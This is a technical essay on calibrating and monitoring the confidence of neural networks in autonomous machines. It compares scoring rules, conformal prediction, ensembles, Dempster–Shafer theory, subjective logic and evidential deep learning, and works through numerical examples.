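| First | 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.211 |
| Constant 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Third | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

The first monitor scores worse than the constant because its wrong probabilities hurt its score more than its slight separation of the decisions helps. Correcting the probabilities would lower its score to 0.180, better than the constant's.

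Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a single decision never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score, which networks are usually trained to minimize, penalizes a wrong decision by 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and by 9.2 at 0.9999. The logarithmic score suits applications in which one confident error can be catastrophic, but a few mislabelled test examples can dominate the result.

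### Turning a raw score into a probability

Most monitors output a distance, a count or an uncalibrated softmax value. Developers turn these scores into probabilities by fitting a map from each score to how often decisions with that score were correct. They need labelled data that the network did not train on, because a network makes far fewer errors on its training data than on other data. The traffic sign network of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka misread hardly any of its training images, so a map fitted to them would give almost every decision a confidence near 1.

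Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides all the class scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 3$, for example, class scores of 6, 3 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax value of the leading class falls from 0.95 to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network makes the same decisions. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ to minimize the logarithmic score on held-out data, and they found that temperature scaling was often the most effective of the methods they compared.

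Temperature scaling needs class scores, so it can't convert a distance or a count. Platt scaling can. It passes any raw score $s$ through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Suppose the fit gives $a = -0.4$ and $b = 4$ for a monitor that counts violated ranges. Counts of 0, 5 and 12 then become confidences of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.31. For a classifier with two classes, temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$ (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

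Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and requires only that a higher raw score never receives a lower probability. In the first table, decisions at confidence 0.60 are correct 80% of the time, and those at 0.80 are correct 60% of the time. This breaks the rule, so the method pools the two rows and gives both a probability of 0.70. It gives 0.80 to the row at 0.95. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are both older than deep networks. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces Platt scaling to work on support vector machines published in 2000 and isotonic regression to work on decision trees published in 2002.

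Berta and colleagues used proper scores to compare dozens of such methods on about 1,800 dataset-model pairs. Smooth maps did better than methods that sort scores into bins. That is plausible for monitors too, since labelled calibration data are usually scarce and a smooth map needs less of them. Only 41 of the pairs involved images and nearly all the others used tables of data, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about camera images than its size suggests.

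No increasing map can improve a monitor's discrimination, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If a distance ranks correct decisions above wrong ones no better than chance, a good fit will give nearly every decision the same probability, which makes the monitor useless. Calibration also depends on the labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) finds that wrong labels, which are common in medical images because physicians disagree, harm calibration more than they harm training.

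### Combining several monitors

A machine may have several monitors that watch for different problems, but its operator wants one number. Ruchkin and colleagues compute one for machines that have been proved safe under certain assumptions, for instance that the machine started in a suitable state and that it moves as the model in the proof predicts. Each assumption has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds and is calibrated by Platt scaling on its own labelled data. A formula then combines these probabilities into a single confidence that the proof applies.

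If two assumptions must both hold, the natural way to combine their confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. A weighted average is another option, but with equal weights it gives 0.85, which is higher than the probability of the weaker assumption alone. If developers have labelled data from running both monitors together, they can also fit the combination by logistic regression, which uses the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling, or estimate it with Bayes' rule.

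Ruchkin and colleagues prove a bound on the ECE of the product. They assume that:

- the calibration errors of the two monitors are at most $e_1$ and $e_2$ at every confidence level
- the assumptions are independent of each other once the combined confidence is known
- each monitor already captures everything the combined confidence could reveal about its assumption
- knowing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor's output

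The ECE of the product is then at most

$$\max\left(4e_1e_2,\;\; \sigma_1\sigma_2 + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\right)$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the monitors' outputs. With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, the bound is 0.19. For the weighted average, the corresponding bound is never below 0.5, which is almost no guarantee.

Even the product can overstate safety. With monitor errors of 0.05, the bound on its conservative calibration error is 0.30, reached at a combined confidence of 0.55. At that value, the theory guarantees only that each monitor's output was at least 0.55, so each assumption holds with probability at least 0.50 and both hold with probability at least 0.25. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore tried squaring the product as a more cautious formula.

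The independence condition deserves more suspicion than the others. Ruchkin and colleagues describe it as conservative unless the violations share a cause. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause seems to make it conservative. If each holds with probability 0.9 and both always fail together, the true probability is 0.9, while the product is only 0.81. Independence can overstate the probability when only one of the two assumptions needs to hold, as with a pair of redundant sensors. It then gives 0.99, but if fog always disables both sensors together, the true probability is 0.9.

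A machine can stay safe after an assumption fails, so confidence that the assumptions hold is not the same as confidence that the machine is safe. To bound the ECE with respect to safety, Ruchkin and colleagues add two terms to the ECE of the combined monitor. These terms bound how likely the machine is to be safe when its behaviour falls outside the model and when it violates the assumptions.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. It can fail because of a bad combination of starting position and sensor error, or because the hill is steeper than the proof assumes. In the second, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay 10 to 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the runs, a fin could get stuck, making the vehicle turn too slowly.

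For the car, the product predicted safety clearly better than either monitor. Its ECE was 0.13, against 0.29 and 0.24 for the two monitors. Given a random safe case and a random unsafe one, it ranked the safe one higher 78% of the time, against 70% and 67%. For the underwater vehicle, the product was only slightly better than the better monitor, with an ECE of 0.107 against 0.111 and a correct ranking 82% of the time against 80%. Logistic regression reduced the ECE to 0.08, but it needs data from both monitors at once, which removes the advantage of developing them separately.

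They then repeated the fit with a heavier penalty on overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product no longer overstated safety on average in any bin. For the car, the product's worst overstatement stayed at about 0.18, because one monitor became less cautious where its confidence was above 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for the final judgment of safety.

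### Conformal prediction

The methods so far attach a number to one decision. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) applies it to networks that predict whether a machine can reach an unsafe state within a given time. Calculating this exactly would be too slow during operation, so a network learns to approximate the calculation, and the monitor has to detect when the network is wrong.

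The procedure has four steps.

1. Developers set aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, the calibration set.
2. They compute a strangeness score for each example, usually 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct class.
3. For a new input, the monitor tries each class in turn. It computes the strangeness the input would have if that class were correct, counts the calibration scores that are at least as large, adds 1, and divides by the size of the calibration set plus 1. The result is the class's p-value.
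4. The monitor keeps every class whose p-value is above a chosen error level ε.

Take nine calibration scores: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. For a new state, the network gives "safe" 0.8 and "unsafe" 0.2. If "safe" is correct, the strangeness is 0.2. Four calibration scores are at least that large, so the p-value is 5/10 = 0.5. If "unsafe" is correct, the strangeness is 0.8, which no calibration score reaches, so the p-value is 1/10 = 0.1. At ε = 0.2 the set contains only "safe". At ε = 0.05 it contains both classes, because nine examples are too few to rule anything out at that level. (Bortolussi and colleagues include a random element in the p-values, which changes the numbers slightly.)

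Bortolussi and colleagues avoid fixing ε in advance by using two numbers. They define confidence as 1 minus the second-largest p-value, here 0.9, and credibility as the largest p-value, here 0.5. There is most reason to trust a decision when both are high, because the prediction set then contains exactly one class for a wide range of ε.

This "confidence" is not the probability that the decision is correct, although Bortolussi and colleagues informally describe it that way. Suppose the network is very accurate and all nine calibration scores are below 0.05. A new state for which the network gives "safe" 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.4 gets a p-value of 0.1 for both classes, because either label would give it a higher score than any in the calibration set. Its confidence is therefore 0.9 even though the network's outputs for the two classes are close, and only its low credibility, 0.1, shows that something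 is wrong.

Bortolussi and colleagues therefore train a second classifier on pairs of confidence and credibility to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, and penalize it more for missing a wrong one. In five of six simulated systems, which included an artificial pancreas and a helicopter, this classifier rejected all the wrong predictions. However, when they trained the network twice on the same data, states far from any error could have high credibility the first time and low credibility the second, and the classifier then rejected many correct predictions.

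### What the coverage guarantee covers

The guarantee for the sets is

$$P(\text{correct class is in the set}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The guarantee requires only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new case's strangeness score is equally likely to take any rank among the ten in the example, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. The set leaves out the correct class only if the new case ranks among the strangest, and ε limits how often this happens. A poor network produces larger sets, but they still contain the correct class as often as guaranteed.

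The probability is an average over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case, so it doesn't apply to one particular decision. Suppose a fifth of all scenes are foggy. Prediction sets that contain the correct class in every clear scene and in half of the foggy ones have a coverage of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee even though the sets miss the correct class in half of the foggy scenes.

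The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with a single class, which are the ones an operator acts on. With two classes, a set that contains both always includes the correct one. In an extreme case that the guarantee allows, 800 of 1,000 sets contain both classes and the other 200 contain only one, which is wrong in 100 of them. Coverage is again exactly 90%, but half of the single-class sets are wrong.

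Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with frames from another drive, because each one resembles its neighbours. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats whole episodes, such as separate drives, as the exchangeable cases. Its monitor uses only images to decide whether a machine has obeyed a rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from pedestrians over the last few seconds. The monitor predicts the margin by which the machine obeyed the rule, then subtracts an allowance based on its errors in the calibration episodes. If it predicts a margin of 6 metres and the allowance is 1.5 metres, it certifies a margin of at least 4.5 metres.

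Operators can change the rules after deployment without invalidating the calibration, as long as each new rule combines the same basic conditions with "and" and "or". The margin of such a rule is found by taking minimums and maximums of its conditions' margins, which can't increase the largest error. Hoxha and colleagues guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the certified margin is valid at every moment of a new episode. They also offer a weaker guarantee that it is valid, with the same probability, at one randomly chosen moment. On recorded drives from the car company Waymo, the monitors reached the promised coverage.

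A guarantee can also cover false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a failure monitor for robots whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor takes its alarm threshold from a calibration set of successful runs. If new runs are exchangeable with these, the share of successful runs with a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee does not cover the share of failures the monitor detects, because the calibration set contains no failures.

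### One decision belongs to many groups

The fog example is an instance of the reference class problem, an old difficulty in probability theory. To state the probability of a single event, we count how often similar events happened, but the event belongs to many groups with different frequencies. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of a forecaster who wants the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year. The forecaster can report the death rate of a group Alice belongs to, but she belongs to many.

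Even when a score is calibrated, the probability it stands for can depend on how one groups people. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) gives an example in which an algorithm assigns everyone a risk score of 8. The outcome happens to 80% of white people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds alike, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But it happens to 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score means 80% if one treats her as white or as 20, 67.5% if one treats her as a woman, and 70% if one uses all three facts.

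The same thing happens with a traffic sign classifier. Suppose it gives 10,000 decisions a confidence of 0.9, and 9,000 of them are correct. Of these decisions, 500 were made at night, and 350 of those (70%) were correct. The 10,000 also include 400 decisions about stop signs, of which 380 (95%) were correct. Twenty of the stop signs were seen at night, and 15 of those decisions (75%) were correct. For a stop sign at night, 0.9, 0.7, 0.95 and 0.75 are therefore all accurate frequencies. A second monitor that takes the time of day into account might give this decision 0.7. Both monitors can be perfectly calibrated, since each number is correct relative to the information that the monitor uses.

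*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes the same effect as a loss of information when a monitor compresses an input into a single score. A calibration curve can't show this loss because the curve contains only the scores. One remedy is to require calibration in more groups, but Hu shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. If a network makes any errors, the decisions it got wrong form a group, and in that group its accuracy is zero even where its confidence is 0.9.

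Höltgen denies that this is a real problem. He holds that no event has a single true probability. Every probability comes from a method that makes a prediction from some features of the situation, and different methods may be calibrated on different sets of events. People should choose a method that is calibrated on the sets that matter to them. For decisions, these are sets of events with equal stakes, because the total loss is predictable only if the probabilities match the actual frequencies at each level of stakes. A car maker should therefore calibrate separately for stop signs and parking signs, because misreading a stop sign is much more dangerous.

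This gives engineers a reasonable way to choose groups, but it doesn't help passengers approaching a stop sign at night, for whom the frequency over all stop signs may be far too optimistic. Höltgen also concedes that calibration on a small set of high-stakes decisions is too much to expect, and suggests caution there.

Narrower groups also contain less data, which makes calibration errors easier to miss. Suppose a monitor's confidence is too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of decisions. By Höltgen's calculation, up to about a tenth of samples of 200 decisions would show an error below 0.05, making the monitor look almost calibrated. With samples of 500, the share falls to 0.4%. The group of stop signs at night has only 20 decisions, but its frequency of 0.75 doesn't show this, because 7,500 correct decisions in 10,000 would give the same frequency.

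## Third view: belief must show how much evidence there is

A probability of 0.5, for example, does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and counted about 5,000 heads gives the next toss a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a question with two possible answers may also settle on 0.5, having no reason to prefer either. On the third view, a monitor should distinguish these cases by showing how much evidence supports the decision, how much counts against it and how much is missing.

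The difference matters when a machine can do more than act or stop. With the losses used earlier, 1 for an unnecessary stop and 99 for acting on a wrong decision, stopping has an average loss of 0.5 if the decision is correct with probability 0.5. Suppose the car can also slow down and take another picture, at a loss of 0.1. If the 0.5 reflects ignorance and the new picture settles the question, the car drives on when the decision was correct and stops when it was wrong, so the total loss is 0.1. But if the probability is 0.5 because snow covers the sign and half of all signs that look like this are not what the network takes them for, the new picture shows the same snow. The car then stops anyway, and the average loss is 0.6.

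The case for showing how much evidence there is is weaker when the only options are to act or stop, because the average loss then depends only on the probability. But this assumes the probability is right, and a probability estimated from 20 decisions may well be wrong.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as a coin toss, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that a classifier's class probabilities are estimates of the true probabilities, made from a limited sample. Epistemic uncertainty concerns how far those estimates may be from the true values.

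Representing how much evidence there is requires a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. Before the first toss of an unknown coin, the distribution over its probability of heads might be flat from 0 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, about half of them heads, it is a narrow peak near 0.5. Both have a mean of about 0.5, but only the flat one represents ignorance about the coin.

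Bayesian methods obtain such a distribution by treating the network's weights as unknown. Every possible setting of the weights gets a probability given the training data, and each makes its own prediction. Nobody can compute the distribution exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, for example with an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights or on different parts of the data. If the networks' outputs differ widely for an input, the epistemic uncertainty is high.

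The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy. For two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the outcome is certain. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with outputs $p_1$ to $p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the split is

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks is the aleatoric part, and the remainder $I$, called mutual information, is the epistemic part. Mutual information measures how much we would learn from the correct answer about which of the networks to believe. The table shows two invented ensembles of ten networks that judge whether a shape is a pedestrian.

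| Outputs | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five give 0.99, five give 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Developers can also use the split to choose which inputs to label for training. Rueß and Burton note that labelling an input on which the networks differ reduces the epistemic uncertainty. Labelling an input on which they all give 0.5 achieves little.

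### A certainty of 90% from dropout

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so some developers imitate an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that disables randomly chosen neurons so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout also disables neurons in operation, running the network many times on the same input with different neurons disabled each time. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) gives the example of 100 such networks, 10 of which deviate, from which one may estimate that the network's certainty is (100 − 10)/100 = 90%.

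This 90% is the rate at which thinned copies of one network agree when given the same input, not the rate at which they are correct. If all 100 copies give the same wrong answer, the certainty is 100%. The figure also depends on how many neurons the developers disable, since copies that lack 1% of their neurons will differ less than copies that lack half. Running 10,000 passes instead of 100 would measure the agreement more precisely but bring it no closer to the probability of being correct. To estimate that probability, developers would have to calibrate the agreement rate on labelled data, like any other raw score.

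Separately trained networks give a more meaningful spread, but they usually share their training data and can share its gaps. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses an argument that epistemic uncertainty has two parts, the spread of the predictions and the distance of their average from the truth. An ensemble shows only the spread, so if ten networks make the same mistake, their uncertainty appears low.

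Hoarau proposes a test of whether the ensemble's spread can be trusted. It groups the inputs for which the ensemble gives the same set of outputs and compares these outputs with how often the event happens in that group. Suppose two networks give 0.7 and 0.9, so the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.01. If the event happens in 80% of these cases, the average squared gap between the frequency and the outputs is also 0.01, and the ensemble passes. If it happens in 60%, the average squared gap is 0.05, so the variance understates the error.

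The test is stricter than ordinary calibration because when two groups have the same average but different spreads, the average must be right for each. The squared gap equals the variance plus the square of the error in the average, here 0.2² = 0.04, so an ensemble fails only when its average is wrong. A single calibrated network passes with a spread of zero. The test can therefore detect misplaced confidence but not a failure to account for missing evidence.

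### Masses instead of probabilities

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents ignorance directly. It starts with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and distributes a total mass of 1 among them. Unlike probability, mass can also go to a group of possibilities without being divided among its members. Mass on the whole list represents ignorance about which possibility is true.

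Suppose a monitor considers every traffic sign class and puts 0.3 on "stop", 0.5 on "stop or yield" and 0.2 on the whole list. The belief in a claim is the total mass that implies it, and its plausibility is the total mass that is compatible with it. Here the belief in "stop" is 0.3 and its plausibility is 1. The belief in "yield" is 0 and its plausibility is 0.7. In symbols,

$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

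where $m(B)$ is the mass on the group $B$. The interval between belief and plausibility shows how much is undecided.

Observations can refute these two numbers if one reads them as bounds on a frequency. A belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1 would be wrong if only 850 of 1,000 such decisions turned out correct. But the theory doesn't require this reading, and without it no count of correct answers contradicts a mass. Even with it, a monitor that leaves everything undecided can't be refuted, since an interval from 0 to 1 fits any result.

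Dempster's rule combines masses from two sources. Say a classifier puts 0.9 on "this decision is correct" and leaves 0.1 undecided, while a monitor puts 0.6 on "wrong" and leaves 0.4 undecided. The rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other:

| | Monitor: wrong, 0.6 | Monitor: undecided, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: correct, 0.9 | conflict, 0.54 | correct, 0.36 |
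| Classifier: undecided, 0.1 | wrong, 0.06 | undecided, 0.04 |

The decision can't be both correct and wrong, so the rule discards the conflicting 0.54 and divides the other three products by the remaining 0.46. This leaves 0.783 on "correct", 0.130 on "wrong" and 0.087 undecided.

The alarm has reduced the belief in the decision from 0.9 to 0.783, which may seem too little. The result depends heavily on the classifier's 0.9, which is probably too high if it comes from softmax. If the classifier had put only 0.6 on "correct", the result would have been 0.375 for the decision, 0.375 against it and 0.25 undecided. Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, as Cheng, Gulati and Yan mention. A classifier and a monitor that reads its activations are hardly independent, because both depend on the same picture and weights.

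### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave an example against Dempster's rule in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Only the tumour has mass from both doctors, and the product of those masses is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by itself, so it gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

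One defence is that the rule's result follows from its inputs. Each doctor gave no mass to the other's diagnosis, which rules it out completely. If both are right about that, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule gives the same result for two witnesses who each consider the other's account impossible. On this defence, the error was to treat the doctors as infallible.

Developers can correct that error by discounting each source, which means moving part of its mass to "undecided". If each doctor is unreliable one time in ten, a tenth of each doctor's mass moves to "undecided". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, with 0.05 undecided. This result is sensible, but it depends on knowing how reliable the sources are, which requires labelled cases.

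Others have replaced the rule. Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, mention considerable confusion and controversy over how Dempster–Shafer theory combines beliefs. They prefer subjective logic, a calculus by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang that offers different operators for different situations. Averaging fusion, for example, is meant for two sources that observe the same process at the same time, as a classifier and its monitor do. Each source's belief is weighted by the other's uncertainty:

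$$b = \frac{b_1u_2 + b_2u_1}{u_1+u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{2u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two beliefs in a claim, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the undecided masses. For the classifier and the monitor above, this gives 0.72 correct, 0.12 wrong and 0.16 undecided. Dempster's rule left only 0.087 undecided, so the amount of ignorance an operator sees depends on which combination rule the developers chose.

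### Opinions from counts

Subjective logic calls its combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty an opinion. It can derive an opinion from counts, which answers the question of where the masses come from. With $r$ observations in favour of a claim and $s$ against it,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where $b$ is belief, $d$ is disbelief, $u$ is uncertainty and $W$ is a constant, normally 2. To get a single probability, one adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief, $p = b + ua$. The base rate $a$ is the probability one would assume without any evidence.

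| Right | Wrong | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability at $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.794 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |

The first and last rows are the two cases that a single probability of 0.5 cannot distinguish. The formula also gives an uncertainty of 0.091 for the 15 correct decisions in 20 about stop signs at night, but 0.0002 for 7,500 in 10,000, although both are 75% correct.

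Each opinion in subjective logic corresponds to a second-order distribution of the kind Bayesians use, so the two approaches agree on simple counts. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinion formed from 8 right and 2 wrong decisions matches the result of starting with a flat distribution over the probability and updating it on those ten decisions with Bayes' rule.

The uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, not on their relevance. If a monitor's developers count 10,000 decisions in clear weather and then use the opinion in fog, the uncertainty stays at 0.0002. They still have to choose the group in which to count, so the reference class problem remains, but a small group now at least produces a large uncertainty.

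Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan apply opinions to whole networks in a framework called DeepTrust. It gives each training example an opinion and starts each weight at maximum uncertainty. It then combines these opinions by following the network's arithmetic, with fusion in place of addition. During training, an output close to the correct label counts as positive evidence and any other output as negative. The network's opinion is a fusion of its output neurons' opinions.

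In one experiment, Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan altered the labels of a growing share of the training digits and marked these examples as fully uncertain. The accuracy of a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons fell from 90% with intact labels to 68% with 30% of them altered and 36% with all of them altered. Its trust value, the probability $p$, fell from 78% to 50% by the time a fifth of the labels were altered, then stayed there. A network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons had almost the same accuracy throughout, but its trust value settled at 25%. The researchers conclude that accuracy and trustworthiness need not go together, and recommend using the trust value to choose between designs. However, the first network's trust value stayed at 50% while its accuracy dropped from 68% to 36%, so the trust value is a poor guide to how often a network is right.

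DeepTrust also doesn't use the input's value in its calculation, so it can't distinguish decisions by their inputs and can't serve as a runtime monitor. In another test, a network predicted from polls that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US presidential election, and DeepTrust gave "Clinton wins" a trust value of only 0.21, against 0.5 for "Trump wins". But DeepTrust's opinion of the network came from comparing its outputs with the actual election results, which nobody had before the election.

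Subjective logic also has a narrower use in calibration tests, which already count right and wrong decisions. *Quantifying calibration error in modern neural networks through evidence based theory* (2024) applies it to the evaluation of the expected calibration error. One could, for instance, attach an opinion to every bin. Ten decisions at a confidence of 0.95, eight of them correct, would then get a belief of 0.667 and an uncertainty of 0.167. The uncertainty reflects the small number of decisions, which makes the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin weak evidence of miscalibration.

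### Networks that output their own evidence

In operation there are no counts for the input at hand. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, therefore train a network to output evidence. They replace the softmax step with a ReLU and interpret the output $e_k$ as the amount of evidence for class $k$. With $K$ classes, the belief in each class and the uncertainty are

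$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$$

If a digit classifier outputs 40 for one class and 0 for the other nine, $S$ is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. If all outputs are zero, the uncertainty is 1 and every digit gets a probability of 0.1, which is sensible when the input isn't a digit, such as a picture of a shoe. Each set of outputs defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The monitor computes the uncertainty from a single run of the network, whereas dropout requires many.

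The training loss combines the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, and a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes. The penalty, which Sensoy and colleagues phase in over the first ten passes through the data, pushes the network towards high uncertainty on examples it can't classify.

When Sensoy and colleagues rotated a picture of a 1, a standard network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax values. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. They also tested networks trained on digits on pictures of letters, and the evidential network spread its probabilities far more evenly than a standard network, an ensemble or a network using dropout. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, against 99.4% for the standard network.

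*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) reports that evidential models match ordinary networks on relatively simple problems but do worse on harder ones, because they fail to learn from some training examples. It adds a loss term that rewards evidence for the correct class.

### Does the evidence measure knowledge?

In subjective logic, an $r$ of 40 means that someone observed 40 cases. In an evidential network, $r$ is the output of a neuron, not a count of observations, and whether it behaves like a count depends on the training.

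Bengs and colleagues argue that training can't teach a network to show how much evidence it has. A network can learn ordinary probabilities because a proper scoring rule gives the true ones the best expected score. The second-order distribution has no true value to aim for, since the labels show only outcomes. The loss may even be lowest when the network shows more certainty than the evidence supports. Under squared error, the average loss of a spread-out distribution is the loss of its mean plus its variance, so without a penalty the best choice is always a single point, whether the network has seen ten tosses of a coin or 10,000.

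The penalty prevents this, but its weight then determines the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and found the distribution that minimized the loss for each of several weights. The table gives each distribution's uncertainty on a scale from 0, for a single point, to 9.97, for a flat distribution.

| Weight of the penalty | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
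| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 5.98 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

Bayes' rule, starting from a flat distribution, would give about 9.2, 6.0 and 2.7, so a weight of 0.5 happens to be right for this coin. It is wrong for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, where Bayes' rule gives about 1.5 after 100,000 tosses and the simulation with a weight of 0.5 gives 2.71. A developer would have to know how often the coin lands heads to choose the right weight.

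Large networks can do worse, because the penalty applies to every training example, so its influence never fades. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) analyzed several common evidential losses in the limit of unlimited data. The total evidence for a familiar input approaches 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the evidence approaches 100 and the uncertainty approaches 10/110 ≈ 0.09. With λ = 0.001, the uncertainty approaches 0.01. The formula doesn't include the size of the training set. When Shen and colleagues trained four kinds of evidential network on growing amounts of data, accuracy rose but the epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

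They also found an error in the proofs of two of Bengs and colleagues' three theorems. The proofs took the entropy of a single point to be 0, when it is minus infinity. With this corrected, the theorem that too small a weight keeps uncertainty from falling as data accumulate no longer holds. The theorem about too large a weight becomes stronger, because the uncertainty does not vanish for any weight above zero.

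The exact formula doesn't cover the original network of Sensoy and colleagues, because Shen and colleagues analyse a version of its loss that penalises all evidence, while the original exempts evidence for the correct class. But with this exemption, if the class of an input is never in doubt, more evidence for it always lowers the loss, so training pushes the uncertainty towards zero whether the class has 100 examples or 100,000.

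According to Shen and colleagues, these networks do well on letters and other unfamiliar pictures because training makes the total evidence large on familiar inputs, and it tends to be smaller elsewhere, so the total works as an out-of-distribution detector. If so, high uncertainty means the same thing as an alarm on the first view, that the input doesn't resemble the training data. But the evidence isn't guaranteed to be smaller on unfamiliar inputs, because the loss leaves the output there largely unconstrained. Hein and colleagues' result about ReLU networks suggests that evidence may grow without limit far from the training data, and the uncertainty would then shrink to zero.

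Shen and colleagues suggest returning to ensembles. Their method trains several networks on random parts of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting uncertainty does fall with more data, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar pictures and wrong decisions. The final network is still fast to run, but training takes more computation. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) defines the uncertainty such methods should aim to reproduce as how much a network's predicted probabilities would vary if one retrained it on new training sets of the same size. This gives epistemic uncertainty a definite meaning, although measuring it exactly would take unlimited new data.

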